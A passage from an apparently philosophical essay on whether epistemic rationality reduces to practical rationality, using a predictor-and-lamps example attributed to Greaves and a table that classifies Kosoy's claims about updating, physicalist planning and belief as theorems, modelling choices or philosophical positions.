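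The idea runs into difficulty when beliefs affect the world, for example when a predictor reads them. Suppose an agent can see that a lamp is on, and a machine reads how confident the agent is of this. If the agent is certain that the lamp is on, the machine tosses a coin for each of ten hidden lamps to decide whether to turn it on. If the agent is certain that the visible lamp is off, the machine turns on all ten. Let the penalty for each belief be the squared difference between the agent's probability that the lamp is on and the truth, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. An agent that is certain the visible lamp is on does best by assigning probability 1/2 to each hidden lamp, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. An agent that is certain the visible lamp is off and the hidden lamps are on has a total penalty of only 1. The goal of accuracy therefore favours an obviously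 false belief. The philosopher Hilary Greaves concluded from cases like this that epistemic rationality is not a matter of bringing about good consequences.

Kosoy could accept that the false belief is the better one to have if the agent is rewarded for accuracy. Someone who separates the two kinds of rationality would say that the agent gains by believing badly. Calculation can't settle their disagreement, because they agree about every number in the example.

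### Theorems, modelling choices and a philosophical position

| Claim | Status | What would restore the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated beliefs depend on lost rewards | A theorem for maximin agents that keep to their plans, if their credal sets are like the urn's | Storing the initial set and all the evidence, or giving up consistency |
| Physicalists plan by theories under which their choices matter | A consequence of choosing a policy before observing anything | A separate score for how well each theory fits the evidence |
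| Finding out can do harm | A modelling choice, which requires the conservative bridge transform and a suitable loss function | A loss function that ignores the programs an agent runs for information |
| Standards for belief come from standards for action | A philosophical position | A notion of evidential support that doesn't depend on goals |

The theorem gives Kosoy's philosophical position little support, because it already assumes that updating should keep the agent to its plans, which is a standard for action. Someone who thinks belief comes before goals can accept the mathematics and deny that the updated state is a belief. On this view, the agent's beliefs consist of the credal set and the evidence, and the constants in its a-measures record what it was trying to achieve.
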